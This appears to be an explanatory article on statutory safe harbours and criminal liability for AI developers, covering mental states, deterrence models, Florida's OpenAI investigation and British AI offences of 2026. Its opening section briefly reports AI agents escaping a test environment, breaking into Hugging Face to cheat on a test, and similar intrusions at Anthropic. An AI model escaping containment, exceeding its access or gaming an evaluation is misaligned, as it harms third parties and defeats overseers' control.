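# Statutory safe harbours from criminal liability for AI developers and executives

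## How criminal law can deter careful developers, and what a safe harbour changes

A statutory safe harbour is a rule in legislation that conduct meeting stated conditions is not an offence, or that courts cannot punish it as one. Safe harbours predate artificial intelligence and appear in health-care law, bribery law and elsewhere. Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in Britain, Italy and the United States debated new crimes aimed at AI. Some of these would apply to frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) and their executives. The people drafting such crimes now have to decide whether they need safe harbours, and of what kind.

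Recent incidents have strengthened the case for creating a new criminal offence. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation with reduced safeguards. They reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to cheat on the test. A human who did the same would have committed several offences, but software cannot commit an offence because it is not a legal person. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that no existing offence squarely fits OpenAI either.

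The argument for caution about criminal liability is that it can overdeter, meaning that people avoid lawful or valuable conduct because they fear being punished for it by mistake. A laboratory that fears prosecution might shelve a useful model, or avoid a safety test that tries to elicit dangerous behaviour from a system, since such a test can go wrong.

Drafters can separate careful developers from reckless ones in four main ways. A scienter floor sets the least blameworthy state of mind sufficient for conviction. A compliance defence protects a defendant who had reasonable precautions in place when the harm happened. Deemed compliance treats anyone who follows a named code or standard as having met the legal duty. Advance approval is a regulator's permission or binding opinion, given before the conduct takes place. Each can fail by rewarding box-ticking compliance, where a company produces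 the required documents and procedures without reducing the risk the rule targets.

### The ladder of mental states

Criminal law grades blame largely by what was in the defendant's mind. Suppose a laboratory runs AI agents in a test environment, and the agents get out and damage another company's servers. The executive in charge could stand on any of five rungs:

- **Intention.** The executive wanted the agents to attack the other company.
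- **Knowledge.** The executive had no wish for an attack but was practically certain that one would follow.
- **Recklessness.** An engineer had warned that the environment leaked. The executive understood the warning and ran the test anyway to meet a deadline, aware of a serious and unjustified risk.
- **Negligence.** Nobody noticed the leak, but a reasonable person in the executive's position would have checked for one.
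- **Strict liability.** The damage is enough for conviction, and the prosecution need not prove a guilty state of mind or carelessness.

The distinction between recklessness and negligence matters most for AI developers because it depends on whether somebody noticed the danger. After the July break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own evaluation runs and, as Slabe recounts, disclosed three intrusions from environments that a misunderstanding had left unsealed. If nobody at a company notices a flaw of that kind, a charge of recklessness is hard to support, and the dispute shifts to what a reasonable laboratory would have checked. Jurors have to make these distinctions, and experiments suggest that they find some of them hard.

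Under a recklessness floor, a laboratory that tests its models thoroughly and records the results creates evidence that a prosecutor can use to prove it knew of the risks. A laboratory that never tests is at worst negligent, unless a court finds that it deliberately avoided learning of them. The floor therefore protects honest mistakes well, but it gives developers little reason to look for risks and, in some cases, a reason not to.

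Recklessness also requires the risk to be unjustified. Every release of a capable model carries some risk, but a developer who knows this is not reckless if the expected benefit is large enough and the precautions are sound. Judges and juries have long experience of making this judgment about drivers and surgeons, but almost none about people who train AI models.

According to Slabe, the US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability, which requires no proof of fault, to regulatory crimes with modest penalties and to "public welfare" offences, such as selling adulterated food or drugs. Where penalties and stigma are severe, the Court presumes that fault is required. Slabe wants a new AI offence but rejects strict liability for it. Transporting nuclear waste has a narrow benefit, so a rule that discourages some of it does society little harm. AI's useful applications are not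 so limited, and a rule that convicts careful laboratories along with negligent ones deters some work the public would want.

### Companies, people and the burden of proof

A court can fine a company, put it on probation, order it to build a compliance programme under supervision or make it withdraw a product, but it cannot imprison it. A corporate conviction harms shareholders and, less directly, managers' careers, whereas a person convicted individually may lose years of liberty and cannot pass the sentence on to anyone else. Some legislatures have made the penalties for individuals severe. The Australian workplace manslaughter offences that Slabe worked on, for example, expose company officers to up to 25 years in prison where negligence causes a death.

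To convict a company, a court must usually first find a guilty person inside it. American courts apply *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), which makes a company liable for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. English law is narrower, though Parliament has recently widened it, and requires the offender to be a senior manager acting within the scope of their authority. Both systems need a human with a guilty mind, so an AI agent breaking into a server is not enough. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed fixing the American doctrine by treating a company's AI systems as if they were its employees. Slabe objects that the company would then be held to have done whatever its system did, regardless of the precautions it took.

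An officer can also be held liable for what others did. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), as Slabe recounts, the US Supreme Court let a senior officer's conviction stand without requiring proof that the officer had committed the criminal act or known about it. An officer could avoid liability by showing that he had been powerless to prevent the violation. An AI statute on that model would protect executives much less than a recklessness offence would.

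The prosecution must normally prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. A statute can shift the burden of proof on some points to the defendant, who then usually has to show only that the point is more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. A statute can also impose a lighter burden, under which the defendant need only produce some evidence on the point and the prosecution must then disprove it.

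Who bears the burden of proof can decide a case. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer's precautions were reasonable. It should acquit if the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were unreasonable, but convict if the developer has to prove on the balance of probabilities that they were reasonable. Slabe defends putting the burden on the developer because the company holds the evidence about its own safeguards. This argument is fair when the company is secretive, but weaker when the evidence is open to everyone and experts disagree about how much testing was enough.

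### Four legal forms of protection

The strongest form of safe harbour is usually a narrower offence. The legislature writes the protection into the definition of the crime, for instance by punishing only a developer who "recklessly" releases a dangerous model. The prosecution must then prove recklessness like any other element, and if it has no evidence of it, the case should end early, perhaps before any charge.

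With **a defence**, the offence is defined without the protective condition, and the developer must raise that condition and often prove it. A defence may lead to the same verdict as a narrower offence, but it does much less to spare the developer an investigation and a trial.

A **presumption** tells the court to treat one fact as established once somebody has proved another. A statute might provide that a developer holding a certificate under a recognised safety standard took reasonable care. If the presumption is rebuttable, a prosecutor can still prove that the developer did not take reasonable care. If it is conclusive, the prosecutor cannot dispute the point, and the presumption amounts to deemed compliance.

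A prosecuting authority can announce that it will not charge certain conduct, as the US Department of Justice did in 2022 for good-faith security research under the federal computer-crime statute. It can issue such a policy quickly and revise it as the technology changes, but a later official can withdraw it, and a federal policy does not bind state prosecutors. The policy is not really a safe harbour, because the conduct remains an offence that another official may charge.

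### The arithmetic of overdeterrence

A simple model shows why these choices affect people who never expect to see a courtroom. An executive goes ahead with a project if

B > q × S

where B is the executive's private benefit, q is the chance of conviction and S is the cost of the sanction to that person, counting prison, lost income and disgrace. The product q × S is the expected sanction.

In an invented example, a careful project has a benefit of B = 5, and the sanction on conviction is S = 300. Courts make mistakes, so even careful work carries some risk of conviction, say 2%. The expected sanction is then 6, which is more than the benefit, so the executive drops the project. A safe harbour that cuts the risk to 0.5% lowers the expected sanction to 1.5, and the project goes ahead. A reckless project with B = 8, the same S and a 40% chance of conviction has an expected sanction of 120,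 so a sensible executive would not pursue it. But if paperwork alone qualifies that project for the safe harbour and cuts the chance of conviction to 1%, the expected sanction falls to 3 and the reckless project goes ahead as well.

| Project | B | q | q × S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, no safe harbour | 5 | 2% | 6 | Executive drops it |
| Careful, with safe harbour | 5 | 0.5% | 1.5 | Goes ahead |
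| Reckless, no safe harbour | 8 | 40% | 120 | Executive drops it |
| Reckless, sheltered by paperwork | 8 | 1% | 3 | Goes ahead |

The careful project breaks even at a conviction risk of about 1.7% (5 divided by 300) and the reckless one at about 2.7% (8 divided by 300). A good safe harbour therefore has to push careful developers' risk below 1.7% while keeping reckless developers' risk above 2.7%. Lowering everyone's risk is easy but worthless on its own, so the value of a safe harbour depends on how well its conditions track real care.

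A smaller penalty is an alternative that gets less attention. In the same example, with no safe harbour at all, any S between 20 and 250 would deter the reckless project without deterring the careful one. At S = 100, the expected sanction is 40 for the reckless project and 2 for the careful one. The argument for a safe harbour therefore rests partly on severe penalties being unavoidable, which they may be. A legislature controls the length of a sentence but not the disgrace or ruined career that comes with a conviction. Reckless developers may also be much harder to catch than the example assumes. If their chance of conviction were 4% instead of 40%, S would have to fall between 200 and 250, and hardly any legislature could set it that precisely.

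The formula omits two losses. B counts only the executive's own benefit, but when a careful project is dropped, society also loses everything that customers, patients and other researchers would have gained from it. The formula also leaves out the harm an investigation does to the executive. Suppose that harm is 20, even if no charge follows, and the careful project has a 20% chance of being investigated. That adds 4 to the executive's expected loss, bringing the total with the safe harbour to 5.5, so the executive still drops the project. This is the practical reason why developers prefer a narrower offence to a defence they can use only at trial.

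### Uncertain standards, and why people gather at a safe harbour

So far q has been fixed, but a developer can usually lower it by taking more care. How much care people take depends on how well they can predict the courts. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) is the standard treatment. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), an earlier working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, sets out the algebra.

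Let x be the amount of risk a developer takes, B(x) the developer's benefit and L(x) the expected loss to everyone else. The best level for society, x\*, is where a little more risk would add as much to the developer's benefit as to everyone else's expected loss, or B′(x\*) = L′(x\*). If courts punish any risk above x\*, and everybody knows it, a self-interested developer chooses exactly x\*. Taking less risk would reduce the developer's benefit without adding legal protection, while taking more would bring the penalty.

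Now suppose the developer knows only the odds. A statute requires "reasonable" care, and no one can tell beforehand where a court will draw the line. Write q(x) for the chance that a court condemns risk level x. If a condemned developer must pay for the whole harm, as in much of civil law, the developer's expected gain is B(x) − q(x)L(x). The effect on that gain of taking slightly more risk than x\* is

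[1 − q(x\*)] L′(x\*) − q′(x\*) L(x\*)

When the total is positive, developers take too little care, and when it is negative they take too much. The term containing 1 − q(x\*) reflects the chance of escaping liability, which weakens any deterrent. The term containing q′(x\*) encourages too much care, because each extra precaution lowers the chance of being held liable. Calfee and Craswell showed that the two effects need not cancel out even when courts are as likely to be too lenient as too harsh. They also found that risk aversion strengthens the incentive to take too much care, and most people facing prison are presumably risk-averse.

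A prison sentence is closer to a fixed penalty than to damages based on the harm. The working paper also covers fixed penalties, for which the effect of slightly more risk, in the notation used here, is L′(x\*) − S × q′(x\*). Another set of invented numbers shows how a fixed penalty can lead to too much or too little testing. Suppose S = 300 and an extra round of testing costs the executive 2. If the testing cuts the chance of conviction from 2% to 1%, it reduces the expected sanction by 3, so the executive will do it even if it prevents harm worth only 0.5. If it cuts the chance only from 0.5% to 0.4%, it reduces the expected sanction by 0.3, so the executive will skip it even if it would have prevented harm worth 10.

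For a catastrophe, the social cost of extra risk, L′(x\*), could far exceed any sanction a court can impose on one person. The formula then predicts too little care, unless added care changes the odds of conviction very sharply. Fear of punishment is more likely to produce excess caution over ordinary harms, where a long sentence can easily outweigh the damage at stake.

Calfee and Craswell also found, using the model, that the traditional advice to raise penalties when offenders are hard to catch holds only in special cases. Under that advice, a 10% chance of punishment calls for ten times the fine. Where people already tend to overcomply, the right multiplier is smaller and may even be less than one. A legislature that lengthened sentences because AI offences are hard to detect could therefore frighten mainly careful developers.

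A safe harbour gives developers a known standard again, but it also leads them to cluster at that standard, because the criminal law gives them no reason to do more than the safe harbour requires. If the drafters set the standard at x\*, this is the ideal outcome. If they set it too low, a cautious developer who had kept a wide margin for fear of the courts now has a reason to drop to the minimum, and the safe harbour increases risk. If the standard requires documents rather than precautions, developers will concentrate on the documents. Real companies also worry about civil suits, their reputation and their own consciences, so they will cluster less exactly than in the algebra, but the incentive remains.

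Companies seem to place a high value on knowing where the legal line is. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large, well-advised corporations will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. When a rule becomes vaguer, a company can adjust its level of care a little, but it gains almost nothing from this, and its risk of getting into trouble with the regulator rises. Industry support for a safe harbour is therefore poor evidence of whether it is lax or strict.

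Slabe writes that a responsible laboratory "would have little to worry about" under a reasonable-precautions defence. According to the economists' analysis, this is true only if laboratories can predict what a court will consider reasonable. Frontier AI laboratories mostly cannot predict this, because testing methods change from one model to the next.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

A criminal investigation in Florida shows how a case proceeds under general law, with no safe harbour for AI. It arose from a shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025 that killed two people. The accused gunman had used OpenAI's ChatGPT in the hours and minutes before the attack. According to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026), his questions included when the campus was busiest and how many victims it takes to attract media attention.

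In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. His legal theory does not require an AI statute, because under Florida law anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may be as responsible for it as the person who commits it (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's spokeswoman called the shooting a tragedy and said the company bore no responsibility.

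The prosecutors' main difficulty is that ChatGPT is not a person. Florida's standard jury instruction on aiding a crime requires a conscious intent that the criminal act be done, which is the most culpable state of mind. Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting. Prosecutors would need to find a person whose state of mind they could attribute to the company, and their subpoenas are consistent with that search. They asked for organisation charts naming executives and senior managers on three dates, a list of employees working on ChatGPT, and the company's policies and training materials on user threats and on reporting crimes to the police. In September Uthmeier was still asking how aware executives had been and, according to WLRN, "What intentionality was there?"

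The high mental element is OpenAI's main protection here, and a substantial one, but the company has no way to end the matter early. Its policies on threats are only evidence, which prosecutors may read as proof that it took care or that it understood the danger. No code sets out when a conversation with a chatbot is alarming enough to report. Uthmeier maintains that these questions should at least have triggered an alert to law enforcement. A company that took the threat of prosecution seriously might report large numbers of harmless users to the police, which would be the kind of overcompliance the economists describe and would reduce users' privacy.

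Florida's investigators also widened the inquiry to cover the murders of two University of South Florida doctoral students, after learning that the main suspect had used ChatGPT. In June 2026 Uthmeier brought a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under a law on unfair trade practices, seeking damages and an end to the alleged practices. On 28 September he asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). A civil court can order such a halt without finding anyone guilty of a crime, so a safe harbour limited to criminal liability would not have prevented the request.

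The criminal investigation was still open in September, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, and no charges had become public by early December 2026. Uthmeier now wants a dedicated offence for companies that own, control or distribute an AI product that takes part in a crime. Penalties would range from fines and payments to victims up to suspension of business in the state. His office did not release the full wording when he announced the plan on 8 September, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), so it is unclear whether the offence would require recklessness, or any guilty state of mind, and whether it would include a defence for a company that had taken precautions. Florida's legislature cannot take up a bill before March 2027 unless the governor or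 legislative leaders call a special session.

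## Two British AI offences of 2026, one enacted with defences and one rejected

The wording of Florida's proposed offence is still unknown, but the full text is public for two AI offences that Britain's Parliament debated in 2026. One, which became law, concerns tools for making images of child sexual abuse. The other, which was rejected, would have applied to anyone who supplied a chatbot that produced certain dangerous content. Each carried a maximum of five years in prison. Neither definition of the basic crime included a word such as "knowingly" or "recklessly", so a careful developer's protection had to come from elsewhere in the text.

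### Tools made for producing abuse images

Offenders take an ordinary image model and train it further on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the result. Making the images was already a crime in Britain, but owning or selling the altered model was not, as the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains. Section 72 of the Act criminalises both in England and Wales, and the next two sections do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. A person commits the offence by making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child abuse images, or by possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers a company that runs such a model for customers over the internet.

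The words "for use" give mainstream developers most of their protection. A general-purpose image model may produce abuse images if a user tries hard enough, but its developer did not make it for that use, and the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was made for that use. Narrowing the offence in this way is the strongest form of safe harbour. The government goes further in the factsheet and promises that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers".

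The factsheet's promise is probably right for ordinary developers, but it does not bind a court, and the statutory wording leaves some cases unclear. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's safety online, had proposed a wider offence, which the government narrowed. She complained that the narrower version caught only files that somebody had "deliberately and exclusively" created for abuse, according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a transcript of the Lords debate of 2 March. Yet nothing in section 72 requires the illegal use to be the tool's only use, or even its main one. Suppose a company adapts a model to make legal pornography and carelessly trains it on images without checking the ages of the people in them. A court would have to decide whether "for use" refers to what the company intended or to what the tool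 is capable of doing.

The other protections differ in which acts they cover and who carries the burden of proof.

| Protection | Acts covered | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested receipt, not kept for an unreasonable time | Possession | Defendant |
| No knowledge and no cause to suspect | Possession, supply, offering to supply | Defendant |
| Preventing, detecting or investigating crime, or criminal proceedings | All, including making and adapting | Defendant |
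| Work of the security services or of Ofcom, the communications regulator | All, including making and adapting | Defendant |
| Internet intermediaries | Giving access, transmitting, temporary copying, storing users' files | Not stated |
| Officers liable only for consent or connivance | Any offence under the section by their organisation | Prosecution must prove consent or connivance |

English judges have sometimes used human rights law to read "prove" in a statute as requiring only some evidence, so a defendant might argue for that lighter burden here.

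**No knowledge and no cause to suspect.** A supplier must show that it did not know what it had and had no cause to suspect, so an honest supplier who missed an obvious warning fails. In effect, the minimum fault required for possession and supply is close to negligence, and the defendant must disprove it. For example, a researcher might download several thousand altered image models in bulk, one of which turns out to be an abuse generator. A suggestive file name or a complaint in the comments could count as cause to suspect. The researcher would have to persuade the court that there was no such sign, or find another defence.

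People who make or adapt a tool cannot use this defence. That is sensible if "for use" refers to the maker's purpose, because makers know their own purpose. But if a court looked only at what the tool was fit for, a maker who had no such purpose could be guilty and have no equivalent defence.

The crime prevention defence covers every act in the offence and is not limited to the police. A charity that builds a detection system, or an AI company studying how offenders alter its models, could argue that it acted to prevent or investigate crime. No official has to approve the work beforehand, but the defendant has to prove its purpose. The defence applies only to a charge under section 72, not to the separate crime of making an abuse image, which a researcher may commit as soon as the tool produces one.

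Members of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ have a defence when they act for the purposes of their agency's functions. Ofcom's defence is wider in one respect, because it also covers people Ofcom engages and anyone who assists it with its online safety work. An outside laboratory that examines a suspect tool for Ofcom can therefore rely on that defence.

**Internet intermediaries.** An internet company does not commit the offence merely by giving access to a network, carrying a user's data without choosing or altering it, or making temporary copies to speed up transmission. A company that stores users' files is also protected if it did not know that a file was an abuse generator when the user uploaded it, and it removed the file promptly on finding out. These protections are written as limits on the offence, and the statute does not expressly require the company to prove them, although English courts can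 place the burden of proof on a defendant who relies on an exception.

Only actual knowledge can end the storage protection, so a site such as Hugging Face would keep it even if it had reason to suspect a file. The site can scan uploads without exposing itself to conviction if it removes what it finds, but the criminal law gives it little reason to scan. A developer releasing its own model cannot use the storage protection, because it covers only files from users who are not under the provider's authority or control.

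**Company officers.** If a company commits the offence, a director, manager, secretary or similar officer is also guilty, but only if they consented to it or connived in it. Connivance roughly means knowing what is going on and letting it continue. Some British statutes also punish officers whose neglect allowed the company's crime, but Parliament left that out here, so a chief executive could not be charged merely for supervising a product team badly. This is much more lenient than the American doctrine from *Dotterweich* and *Park*, which does not require knowledge.

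Prosecutors could not use section 72 at first. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. According to the training provider Datalaw's guide, *Crime and Policing Act 2026 new offences*, a further group of provisions took effect on 29 June, while many offences still awaited regulations. In August the official text still marked section 72 as "prospective", meaning that it had not come into force or had no appointed starting date.

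### Permission to test

To find out whether an image model will produce abuse images, a developer has to prompt it for one. If the safeguards fail, the developer has made an illegal image. A company that never tests its model runs no such risk, so the existing law discouraged careful companies from testing. In the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* of November 2025, the Home Office accepted that the law prevented companies from doing this testing or exposed them to significant legal risk. Developers could not tell when their safeguards failed, or whether a repair had worked.

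The Bill already contained a power to authorise tests of child abuse image generators. The government replaced it with a broader technology testing defence. Lord Hanson of Flint, the Home Office minister in charge of the Bill in the Lords, extended this defence to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). Testers may investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology to produce prohibited material, and whether a technology could be used for that regardless of its maker's intent. The second purpose is the one that matters to mainstream developers.

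A developer needs authorisation to get the defence, even if it tests responsibly. Ministers first have to make regulations, which both Houses must approve in draft. The Home Secretary can then authorise particular testers without a vote in Parliament. The Home Office compared choosing testers to a contractual or regulatory process. An authorisation can carry conditions, and the Home Secretary can change, suspend or withdraw it. Testers may have to pay fees to cover the cost of running the scheme and monitoring compliance.

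The regulations can also create new offences for testers who breach their conditions, punishable by at most a fine. The Home Office argued that the material was too sensitive, and the underlying crimes too grave, to rule out a criminal penalty for a tester that substantially ignored its safety conditions. It is unclear whether such a tester would also lose the testing defence, which a cautious laboratory would want to know before applying. Without the defence, the tester could be prosecuted for the original image offence, which carries a far heavier penalty than a fine.

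Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records ministers telling peers that testing would be subject to strict operational safeguards, and that companies could use the results to design out harmful outputs. Because the scheme approves testing in advance, an authorised tester that keeps to its conditions should face almost no chance of conviction for the test itself. Everyone else's legal position is unchanged, or perhaps slightly worse, since a prosecutor can now point to a lawful route that they did not take. Large developers can pay the fees and handle the application, but a university group or a small open-source project may find it easier to skip the test.

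The government's factsheet of 11 May 2026 still described a power to permit testing and did not mention a scheme in operation. No developer can rely on the defence until ministers have made regulations and authorised that developer, and it is unclear whether they have since done so.

Kidron supported the defence but thought it far too weak, telling the Lords on 2 March that it was "permission, not obligation". Her Amendment 209 would have required providers to assess whether their services could generate child abuse images, and to reduce any risk they found within 14 days. Companies outside the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on internet platforms, would have faced the same standard under the National Crime Agency. Lord Clement-Jones, speaking for the Liberal Democrats, argued that the new offence did nothing about general-purpose models that users could manipulate into producing the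 same images.

The Conservative spokesman sympathised but asked what standard companies' assessments would be measured against, since companies would write their own, and what would happen if one was superficial. Hanson replied that the amendment was unnecessary because the testing defence would reassure companies that wanted to check their safeguards and would support the risk assessments that the Online Safety Act already required of some of them. He said a second set of duties would duplicate Ofcom's work, create legal uncertainty and draw police resources away from catching offenders. Kidron answered that officials could not assure her that the government's own proposals would cover generative models in general. She lost the vote by 121 to 145, according to UK Parliament's record of the division, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

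Kidron was right about incentives. The defence removes one deterrent to testing, but it gives a company that would rather not know the results no reason to test. Her remedy also had a weakness, which the Conservative questions exposed. A duty to produce an assessment invites box-ticking unless a regulator has the staff and expertise to tell a serious test from a token one.

### What the chatbot amendment would have punished

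Kidron returned on 18 March with a much broader set of offences. Her lead proposal, Amendment 422D, dealt with chatbots and violence. She told peers about Sewell Setzer, an American boy who killed himself after a chatbot, by her account, coerced and encouraged him. She also cited tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan attacks such as a school shooting. Parallel Parliament has the amendment's text and her speech.

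Subsection (1) made it an offence to "create, supply, or otherwise make available" a chatbot that produces listed content. Subsection (2) listed that content: language promoting terrorist offences or real-world violence, tactics or target selection for either, content that threatens national security, and content encouraging activity that threatens public safety. The offence did not require anyone to act on the content or suffer harm. In her explanatory note, Kidron described tactics that "would result in terrorist offences", but the operative wording was broader, so a chatbot that explained an ambush to a military historian would arguably have produced tactics for real-world violence.

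It was also unclear whether "produces" meant that the chatbot had produced such content at least once or that it could do so. A House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (2026) summarised the wider package as creating offences about chatbots that "can" make illegal content. On that reading, almost every capable chatbot would qualify, because every chatbot's safeguards can be bypassed by someone.

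Subsection (1) named no mental state. English courts presume that Parliament intends a serious offence to require a guilty mind unless the wording or context clearly indicates otherwise, so a judge might have required proof that the supplier knew what its chatbot produced. But the rest of the package, including a separate defence of reasonable steps that the accused had to prove, suggested strict liability. Clement-Jones, a supporter, called the proposals "strict offences" on 16 April, as Parallel Parliament records.

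**Subsection (3)** punished anyone who created or supplied a chatbot without assessing the risk that it would produce the listed content, even if the chatbot was harmless. It had no exemption for unreleased prototypes, and the definition of a chatbot was wide enough to include a student's project. It also set no standard for the assessment, so a page of general assurances might have been enough.

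**Subsection (4)** applied to a provider that identified a risk and took no steps to "mitigate or manage" it before releasing the chatbot to the public. This comes closest to recklessness, because it required the provider to have noticed the danger. It was stricter than an ordinary recklessness offence because the prosecution would not have had to prove that the risk was serious or unjustified, but weaker because a provider that took some feeble step could argue that it had complied. A company that wrote a shallow assessment and found no risks would have satisfied subsection (3) and stayed outside subsection (4).

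Subsection (5) set the same five-year maximum sentence for a missing assessment as for a chatbot that helped someone plan a massacre. Judges could have sentenced the two very differently.

### Could a careful developer still have been convicted?

Under Amendment 422D alone, a company could be convicted despite taking thorough precautions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company tests its chatbot thoroughly, writes up the results and trains it to refuse 99.999% of requests for help with violence. If users make 20 million such requests in a year, the chatbot still answers 200 of them. The company has met subsections (3) and (4), but neither is a defence to subsection (1), and a single answer might be enough for a conviction. Better precautions would reduce the number of violations but could not guarantee that there were none.

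The Lords sent the offence to the Commons with a compliance defence. The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Marshalled List of Motions and Amendments* lists the offence, previously 422D, as Lords Amendment 360 and the defence as Lords Amendment 371. To rely on the defence, an accused developer would have had to prove both that it had taken reasonable steps to avoid the offence, including a written risk assessment, and that it had given users an accessible and transparent way to report the listed content.

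With that defence, the company in the example would probably have been acquitted, but only after an investigation and a trial at which it persuaded the jury that its steps were reasonable. The defence required a written assessment, but a company with an impressive document and poor safeguards could still have been convicted.

Amendment 371 also protected testing. A developer red-teaming a chatbot (deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses) had a defence if the purpose was to make the chatbot compatible with legislation or guidance. No minister had to authorise the test, which made this defence quicker and cheaper to use than the government's scheme for abuse images. But it was less certain, because a developer would learn only after being charged whether it applied. The defence might not have covered research into dangers that no law or guidance yet mentioned.

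Lords Amendment 368 created a parallel set of offences for illegal content and for content harmful to children, in far more detail. A risk assessment, for instance, had to include product testing and red-teaming, and be kept up to date as the chatbot changed. A provider counted as managing the risks effectively if it took nine measures, including moderation systems, age checks and referring users with questions about a current election to the Electoral Commission. This was a kind of deemed compliance, but it protected the provider only against the charge of failing to manage risks. A provider that had taken all nine measures could still be charged because its chatbot produced the content, and would again need the reasonable-steps defence.

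Detailed conditions can also contain drafting errors, which matter when a developer relying on the defence faces five years in prison. One item in Amendment 368 required an assessment of a companion chatbot to ensure that the chatbot used language suggesting that the relationship "is or should be exclusive of other relationships". The drafters almost certainly meant the opposite. Kidron had offered to perfect the wording with both sides of the House, and a later draft would presumably have corrected this.

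The reversed burden matters more here than in section 72. Slabe's contrast between nuclear waste and AI fits the two offences. Society loses little if the law frightens people away from tools made to produce child abuse images, but chatbots have hundreds of millions of lawful users. That is a reason for the law to require the prosecution to prove fault, or at least to define reasonable steps before anyone is charged.

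### The arguments and the votes

Supporters of the amendments argued that victims had no recourse. Kidron said that Ofcom had no duty to handle individual complaints and that the police did not treat a chatbot as a person, so there was no perpetrator to pursue. She also doubted that civil regulation would deter anyone, saying that enforcement under the Online Safety Act had so far produced one fine, of £55,000. Clement-Jones said that a chatbot cannot have a guilty mind but "can be designed to cause" harm, and he wanted any new regulations to remove the need to prove human intent for AI-generated content.

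Lord Davies of Gower, for the Conservatives, asked who would go to prison, listing the software engineer, the employee who pressed the "publish" button, senior managers, investors and the chief executive (Parallel Parliament, 18 March). He also asked whether Apple would be guilty for listing a chatbot in its App Store. Lords Amendment 370 would have settled part of this by making company officers liable for the company's offence only if they consented to it or connived in it, the same test as in section 72. But an engineer who personally "created" a chatbot could have been charged directly. Executives would also have had less protection than the test suggested, because most frontier developers know from their own tests that their safeguards sometimes fail, and a prosecutor could have argued that an executive who read those results and approved the release had consented.

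Peers defeated the government by 203 votes to 148 to pass Amendment 422D, according to UK Parliament. When the Bill returned to the Commons on 14 April, Sarah Jones, the policing minister, asked MPs to reject the whole package. She said regulation was "a more effective and proportionate tool than the criminal law" for chatbots, according to Westminster Brief's transcript of the debate. The government preferred a power to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act by regulations. Jones argued that these regulations would apply to companies abroad and cover products that Kidron's definition missed, such as image generators and some AI toys.

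The overseas point was serious, since most of the large chatbot companies are American and a British prosecutor cannot easily bring a foreign executive to trial. But Lords Amendment 369, part of Kidron's package, would have let Ofcom ask a court for measures to disrupt the business of a chatbot available in Britain, if its provider was already a regulated service. Her supporters in the Commons objected more to the government's timing. One MP compared its approach to waiting for an aircraft to crash before thinking about safety features.

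Parallel Parliament records that the Commons rejected all six amendments that evening, apparently without a separate vote on them. On 16 April Kidron asked the Lords to insist. Hanson said the two sides shared an aim but disagreed about what would be most effective and enforceable in practice, according to Parallel Parliament. Kidron replied that Hanson's regulations would still leave parents and children without redress.

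She lost by 115 votes to 121. The UK Parliament record shows that 46 Conservatives and 37 Liberal Democrats voted with her, and that 117 of the 121 votes against came from Labour peers. Her support had fallen by 88 votes since March and the government's by only 27, so turnout may have decided the result as much as any change of mind. Instead of creating the offences, ministers promised to report to Parliament by 31 December 2026 on their progress towards regulating AI-generated illegal content, unless they had put draft regulations before it by then.

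## A crime for reckless bankers, and whether jurors can apply its test

Kidron's offences would have left a developer to prove that its precautions were reasonable. Under section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*, by contrast, a senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can be imprisoned for up to seven years only if the prosecution proves every element of the offence, including a high degree of fault. This offence is a useful precedent for a crime of recklessly releasing dangerous AI, because bankers also take risks as part of their work and their mistakes can hurt people far outside the company.

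### What a prosecutor must prove

The offence covers senior managers of British banks, building societies and certain investment firms, but not insurers or credit unions. A senior manager is someone who performs a role that one of two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), has designated as a senior management function. The prosecution must prove four things about that person:

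- **Decision.** The manager took or agreed to a decision about how the bank would carry on its business, or failed to take available steps to prevent one.
- **Awareness.** At the time, the manager was aware of a risk that carrying out the decision might cause the bank to fail.
- **Conduct.** In all the circumstances, the manager's conduct fell "far below" what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position.
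- **Causation.** Carrying out the decision caused the failure.

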